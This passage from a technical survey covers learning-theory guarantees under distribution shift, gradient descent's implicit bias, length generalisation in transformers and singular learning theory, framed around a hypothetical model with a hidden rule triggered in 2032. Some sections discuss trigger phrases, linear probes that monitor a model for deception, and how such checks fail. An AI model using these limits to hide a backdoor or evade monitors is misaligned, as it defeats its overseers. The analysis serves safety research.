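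The theorem also assumes that the correct label of an input never changes and that some hypothesis in H is perfect. If the best hypothesis errs on a fraction η of inputs from each distribution, no method can in general bring the combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η = 1%. The rejected inputs may also come mostly from one group of people. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method for a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned faces and recommend collecting better data.

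### A test that accepts or rejects the whole batch

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on a set of examples, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, sought efficient algorithms by asking for less. Their learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and then either rejects the new distribution as a whole or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

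- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of the new inputs.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

This is called testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. A TDS learner only has to check the two sets of inputs for differences that could harm its classifier. It doesn't have to test whether both sets come from the same distribution, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of input variables even in simple cases.

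Suppose each input is a point in the plane, and its label depends on which side of a line through the origin it lies. The training inputs form a round cloud, and their labels determine the direction of the line to within one degree either way. This settles the correct label everywhere except in two opposite wedges, each two degrees wide, which contain about 1.1% (4/360) of the training inputs. The learner then counts how many new inputs fall in the wedges, which requires no new labels. It accepts if about 1% of them do, because it can be wrong only there, and rejects if 30% do.

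For more complicated classes, the learner compares moments, the averages of products of a few input variables. This works if every function f in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials, so that p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up on every input, and the average squared gap between them is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments of the new inputs match those of the training inputs, the gap is small on the new inputs too, and a polynomial that fits the training labels will also fit the new labels.

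TDS learning responds to change more bluntly than PQ learning. In the 2032 example, a TDS learner that needs an error below 5% has to reject the entire batch, including the 90% of inputs on which A and B agree. The definition also lets the learner reject after any change, even a harmless one, because it requires acceptance only when the distributions are identical. Klivans and colleagues prove that if no hypothesis is perfect on both distributions, no TDS learner can avoid an error proportional to λ.

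Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if the training inputs can have any distribution, an efficient TDS learner for a class can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. The converse was already known. When a TDS learner rejects a batch, it has detected some difference between the old and new inputs. Their method repeats the test on smaller and smaller regions to separate those where the TDS learner accepts from those that contain almost only new inputs, and it abstains on the latter.

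PQ learning without assumptions about the training inputs was already known to be hard, so this equivalence implies that TDS learning is hard too, even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses, before it sees the new ones. In the 2032 example, one labelled input from 2032 would separate A from B, but someone would have to think of asking about that year.

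### Which classes have efficient algorithms

The known efficient algorithms that don't require extra labels all assume something about how the training inputs are distributed, for example that they are Gaussian or independent random bits, but nothing about how the new inputs are distributed. The table lists some of these algorithms, where d is the number of input variables and s is the size of a tree or formula. The running times omit constant factors, including those in exponents.

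| Class | Training inputs | Response to change | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian and similar | Accept or reject the batch | polynomial in d/ε | Klivans and colleagues, 2023 |
| All halfspaces, perfect labels | Gaussian | Accept or reject the batch | d^(log(1/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues, 2023 |
| Decision trees | random bits | Accept or reject the batch | d^(log(s/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues, 2023 |

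The learner in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) matches the second row's running time but abstains on single inputs.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias et al., 2026) extends abstention to richer classes of functions. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial that is unusually large on many new inputs but few training inputs, rejects the inputs where it is large, and repeats. When the training inputs are random bits, the algorithm handles DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" clauses) in time d^(log² s), compared with roughly d^(√s) for the best earlier method. When the training inputs are Gaussian and the error rate is fixed, it also handles any function of a constant number of halfspaces in polynomial time.

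*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a technical condition on their moments. For deeper networks with general activation functions, the running time contains a factor of about 2^(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε), where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, t is the depth and ε is the error. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000.

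Some classes are much harder to learn once the inputs can change. A function is monotone if its output never falls from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. Learning monotone functions of d random bits takes roughly 2^(√d) time in the ordinary PAC setting. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that TDS learning of the same class takes at least about 2^d. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, these bounds are about a thousand steps and 10³⁰ steps.

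Imperfect labels also increase the computation needed. Stavropoulos proves that, in his stricter version of TDS learning, algorithms that rely on averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need at least about d^(1/ε) steps to learn a halfspace (a single neuron) over d variables with Gaussian training inputs. With 100 variables and ε = 0.1, that is around 10²⁰ steps, compared with about 40,000 for the perfect-label algorithm in the table.

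### How much reaches language models and agents

None of these algorithms can certify a language model. They would take too long to run, nobody has shown that text satisfies their assumptions about training inputs, and the model classes are so large that the algorithms would need too many examples. For a model with a billion weights and a VC dimension d of similar size, d/ε² is 10¹³ examples at ε = 0.01. A developer could imitate Rejectron by training a second model to agree with the first on old inputs and disagree on new ones. Success would be a useful warning, but failure would not prove that no such model exists.

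The theorems fit better with small classifiers that monitor a large model. A linear probe, for example, is a halfspace: it computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. A TDS test could check whether activations from new traffic fall in regions where the training data determined the probe's answer. It would still require the training activations to be roughly Gaussian and a single linear rule to be accurate both before and after release. If the model represented deception differently after release, λ would be large, and the test could not detect that.

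PQ and TDS learners also need a batch of new inputs before they decide, which is a problem for a chatbot that has to answer each user immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for example once a day on an image filter, and sending the rejected cases to people, which is reasonable when a mistake can be undone.

All these guarantees also allow that training could have picked either A or B. Real training may favour the model without a special rule for 2032, and researchers are trying to establish when it does through theorems about margin, sparsity, length generalisation and singular learning theory. ARC would instead use mechanistic estimates to look for the rule in the weights.

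Guarantees are even harder to give for agents, because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. An agent that deletes the wrong file may then face a situation unlike any in its training data. A test that accepted earlier inputs doesn't cover the new ones that the agent's actions produce. Even if each step had an independent 1% chance of error, an agent would make at least one mistake in about 63% of 100-step tasks.

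Goldwasser and colleagues note that a learner cannot learn even intervals on a line when inputs arrive one at a time in an arbitrary sequence, although it may abstain and is told the correct answer after each input. Suppose the learner knows that 0 lies outside the interval and 1 lies inside it. An adversary presents 0.5. If the learner answers, the adversary can make the answer wrong, and if it abstains, it has failed to classify the input. Either way, the region known to contain the interval's edge is now half as long, and the adversary can repeat the process forever by presenting the midpoint of each new region. An agent's environment is rarely so hostile, but a guarantee for agents would need an assumption that rules out such sequences, and none of the theorems here provides one.

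## Theorems about which solution training picks, and how it extends to new inputs

Training data alone can't distinguish models A and B, which differ only on inputs from 2032 on, but training methods favour some models that fit the data over others. Aaronson asks whether a preference for sparse rules or for a wide margin could explain why trained models already do well on many inputs unlike their training data. An explanation would need a theorem identifying the solution that training selects, and a reason to think that this solution is right on new inputs. Theorists have made much more progress on identifying the solution.

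### Gradient descent and the widest margin

A linear classifier answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, is positive. Suppose some choice of weights labels every training example correctly. Training usually minimises a loss such as ln(1 + e^(−m)) for each example, where m is w·x if the right answer is "yes" and −w·x if it is "no". Doubling the weights of a correct classifier doubles every m and lowers the loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum. The weights therefore grow forever, though only their direction affects the answers.

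Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The maximum-margin direction is the direction of the shortest w for which every m is at least 1.

This happens because each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). If m is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first pulls about 7 times as hard. Doubling the weights changes these values to 20 and 24, and the first then pulls about 55 times as hard. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and w becomes a positive combination of them, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

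The theorem holds for plain gradient descent from any starting point, provided that the step size is small enough, a linear classifier can label all the training data correctly, and the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially. When Soudry and colleagues tried Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum margin. Developers commonly train language models with variants of Adam.

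For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues cover only the training of a single layer, after every ReLU has stopped switching on and off. Lyu and Li later extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They also saw the margin keep growing in networks trained on images, according to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026). But a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, as Soudry and colleagues point out, so maximizing the margin may not determine how the network treats new inputs.

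### An example where margin and sparsity disagree

Suppose the training set has two examples, (2, 1) labelled "yes" and (−2, −1) labelled "no". Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 get both right. Among the weights with m at least 1 on both, the shortest is (0.4, 0.2), so gradient descent converges to its direction. In the same set, (0.5, 0), which ignores the second number, has the smallest sum of absolute values, the usual stand-in for sparsity. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, would converge to the direction of (0.5, 0).

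Both solutions give exactly 1 and −1 on the training examples. On the new input (2, −5), the maximum-margin solution gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, or "no", and the sparse one gives 1, or "yes". If we know which kind of solution training picks, we can predict the answer to a new input, but we can't tell whether that answer is right. The second number is always half the first in the training data, so the data can't show whether it is separate evidence or only a by-product of the first. The sparse solution is right if the second number is only a by-product, but the maximum-margin solution may be right if it is separate evidence.

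Even the prediction can fail if training stops too soon, because the margin improves only logarithmically with the number of steps. Suppose gradient descent starts from the weights (0.1, −0.2) with a step size of 0.1. These weights give 0 on both training examples, so training never removes them and only adds multiples of (2, 1). They add 1.2 to the score of the new input, and after t steps training has added about −(ln t)/5. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" after about 400 steps, or about 10¹³ steps if the starting weights are five times larger.

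A wide margin guarantees how the classifier labels new inputs that are close to training examples. The boundary here is √5 ≈ 2.24 away from each training example, so any new input within that distance of an example gets the same label as that example. No other linear classifier through the origin has a wider margin. This explains why the classifier succeeds on slightly altered examples, if small alterations don't change the right answer. The guarantee doesn't cover the input (2, −5), which is 5.7 away from the nearest example.

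*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers data with more input variables than examples, where infinitely many directions fit the examples and some of them generalise badly. Standard bounds show that a classifier with a large margin generalises well to new inputs, but they apply only when those inputs come from the training distribution.

Some theorems link sparsity to generalisation on inputs longer than any in training. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) cites two such results. Golowich and colleagues proved that an idealised attention head can generalise to longer inputs if the answer depends on only a few of the tokens. Wang and colleagues proved that one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent do so on a task of selecting a few tokens. Sparsity plausibly helps because most of the tokens added in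 a longer input are ones the right rule ignores.

### From short inputs to long ones

Length generalisation is the most developed case of provable out-of-distribution generalisation for transformers. If all training strings are at most 50 symbols long, a string of 150 symbols has probability zero under the training distribution. Yet transformers trained on short strings handle longer ones well on some tasks and badly on others.

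Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, study an idealised learner. For each n, it considers transformers that accept up to n symbols and keeps those that give the right output on every string of up to n/2 symbols. From these it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds together the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, the sizes of the weights and a penalty for attention that depends on the positions of distant tokens. The penalty discourages connections between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

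They prove that this learner generalises with bounded complexity if and only if one fixed algorithm of a certain kind computes the task at every length. The algorithm may use a token's position only by looking a fixed distance back or by following a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions. The complexity limit leaves finitely many such algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training strings are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

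To decide which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a program for balanced brackets checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any position, and that the two counts are equal at the end. C-RASP programs can also decide whether a string has more a's than b's and, with limited use of positions, copy a string in which no symbol repeats. The theorem therefore predicts success on all three tasks.

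No such program can tell whether the number of a's is even, a task known as PARITY. Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers are also outside the theorem's class. To prove this, Huang and colleagues cut an input in half and show that an algorithm of the permitted kind can carry only about C log N bits, for some constant C, from the first N symbols to the rest. Copying a random string of N bits requires all N of them, so every such algorithm fails once N is large enough.

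The experiments matched the predictions. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have no such program. Transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four only requires checking that the last symbol other than e is a b, which a very simple machine could do. The test slightly favoured generalisation, because Huang and colleagues chose training settings that worked on strings of up to about 100 symbols. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern after training on up to 200 symbols and testing on up to 500.

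The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, which the experiments used. It assumes an idealised learner that sees every short string and searches all transformers, which nobody could run. Standard training also lacks the penalty on distant attention, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep the penalty's value small. The original theorem also assumes a fixed set of symbols. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, with guarantees that cover a growing vocabulary.

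### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues prove that some training length is enough but do not say how long it is. Izzo and colleagues gave the first bounds on this length for transformers with one or two layers. They show that, given two models and any long string, there is a short string on which both models behave almost as they do on the long one. So if the models agree on all short strings, they must nearly agree on the long one. For example, if a model's output depends only on the proportion of a's, a ten-symbol string with six a's can stand in for a million-symbol string with 600,000.

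Their bound on the training length for one-layer transformers grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and with the sixth power of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sixth power alone is about 10²⁸. The bound is therefore too large to be useful for language models, but its general predictions held up on small tasks. As test strings got longer, the error levelled off, and it did so at a lower level when the training strings had been longer.

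With more layers, there may be no computable bound on the required length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for C-RASP programs of depth two and for two-layer transformers that don't round numbers inside attention. It shows how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts only strings encoding a solution. For instance, a string encodes 2 × 3 = 6 as two x's followed by three blocks of two z's each, and the program checks the block sizes by counting.

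The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. The program for this equation rejects every string too short to contain x² copies of a symbol, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Training data made up of shorter strings cannot distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. If there were a computable bound on the required length, we could find out whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in positive whole numbers by testing all strings up to that bound. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation, so no computable bound exists.

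This is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues. The learner will eventually succeed, but no general method can determine when it has seen enough data.

Real computers round every number, which restores a bound. For transformers with fixed precision throughout, Yang and colleagues prove that strings of length exponential in the network's size are enough, and sometimes necessary, to distinguish one network from another. For example, a one-layer network with 16-bit numbers can check whether a string contains at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 a's. On shorter strings, it behaves like a network that rejects everything.

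The number of training examples could be larger still, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of examples needed from doubly exponential to exponential by training only on strings with a short description, such as "a million a's followed by a b".

They use this to address an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory. PARITY has a C-RASP program when restricted to strings with at most k a's, so transformers should generalise on it, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues' bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k for this task. For checking whether a string has more than k a's, on which transformers generalise much better, the bound grows only polynomially. The explanation is plausible, but both are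 upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so they don't prove that the harder task needs more.

### Longer strings or more of them

A developer with a limited number of training tokens has to choose between many short strings and fewer long ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove a bound that covers both the number of strings and their length. They represent the comparison between a trained fixed-precision transformer and the correct one as a machine that reads one symbol at a time and never returns to a state it has left. If the longest path through this machine has at most C steps, two transformers that disagree on any string must also disagree on some string of at most C symbols.

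A random string is sure to be informative only if it takes the machine to the end of its path. With s possible symbols, each new symbol advances the machine with probability at least 1/s, so a string of K symbols reaches the end with probability at least

a(K) = Pr[Binomial(K, 1/s) ≥ C].

After training on N random strings of length K, the error on strings of any greater length is at most a constant divided by N × a(K). If s = 2 and C = 10, then a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is about 0.59. Doubling the length of the training strings from 10 to 20 symbols cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600, and the number of tokens by a factor of about 300. Making the strings much longer than 20 symbols helps little more.

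In experiments with ordinary training, Henry and colleagues also found that using longer strings could greatly reduce how many were needed. They kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy, as the theorem assumes. They acknowledge that the bound doesn't yet give realistic figures for particular models, because its constants depend on how many different numbers the network can represent.

For fixed-precision networks, these results rule out one version of the hidden rule that takes effect in 2032. A network of limited size can't count indefinitely, so it can't answer correctly on every string up to length C and then behave differently on longer ones.

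The exact theorem, however, covers a trigger phrase only by assuming that the network is right on every short string, including those that contain the phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, so no training set could include them all. The version for random strings allows a small error rate, and a network could stay within that rate while failing on a rare phrase.

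### The shape of the loss

Henry and colleagues' bound also covers a learner called Guess & Check, which draws weights at random until they fit all the training data. This learner favours functions that many settings of the weights compute. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes a similar preference in Bayesian learners more generally. After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nℓ), where ℓ is the setting's average loss. A group of similar settings can therefore be likely because its loss is low or because it contains many settings that are almost as good as the best one.

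The number of good settings depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. If a network has a single weight w and its loss near the minimum is w², the settings whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings whose loss is within a small ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A low λ indicates a broad, flat basin, which the theory treats as a simpler solution.

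Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, present Watanabe's main formula. The negative logarithm of a basin's share of the probability, before normalising, is approximately

nℓ + λ ln n.

The learner is more likely to select the basin where this quantity is smaller. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one and a λ lower by 10. The simple solution is more likely as long as 10 ln n is greater than 0.01n, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. At 1,000 examples, the odds in its favour are about 10²⁵ to one. Beyond 9,100, the accurate solution is more likely.

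If two solutions give the same answers on all training inputs, their losses are equal, and more data never reverses the preference for the one with lower λ. The odds in its favor are roughly n, the number of training examples, raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 1 and a million examples, the simpler solution is about a million times as likely. A model with a special rule for 2032 probably has a higher λ than one without it, because some of its weights must encode the extra rule. A Bayesian learner would then favor the model without the rule, even though both models give the same answers on every training example.

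The simpler solution may also be the worse one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks with equal training performance can compute their answers in essentially different ways and so generalise differently. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, which affects a network's internal structure only indirectly. If what people want is complicated, training could pick a simple but misaligned solution over an aligned one with slightly lower loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want a theory that connects patterns in the data to a network's structure, and that structure to the network's behaviour.

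The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learners that holds under technical conditions as n grows. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent, which ends at a single setting of the weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this setting need not be among the most probable ones. It is a hypothesis that gradient descent favors the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, with n increasing as training proceeds.

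The evidence from trained networks is more limited. Researchers can estimate λ for a particular network, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite several studies that found the theory a useful guide to how structure develops during training. Small language models, for example, first learn which word tends to follow another, then longer patterns, and later how to match nested brackets. This fits a preference for simple solutions early in training, but it doesn't establish that training ends at the solution with the lowest λ. The coefficient also depends on the training distribution, so even an exact value would not show how the network behaves on other inputs.
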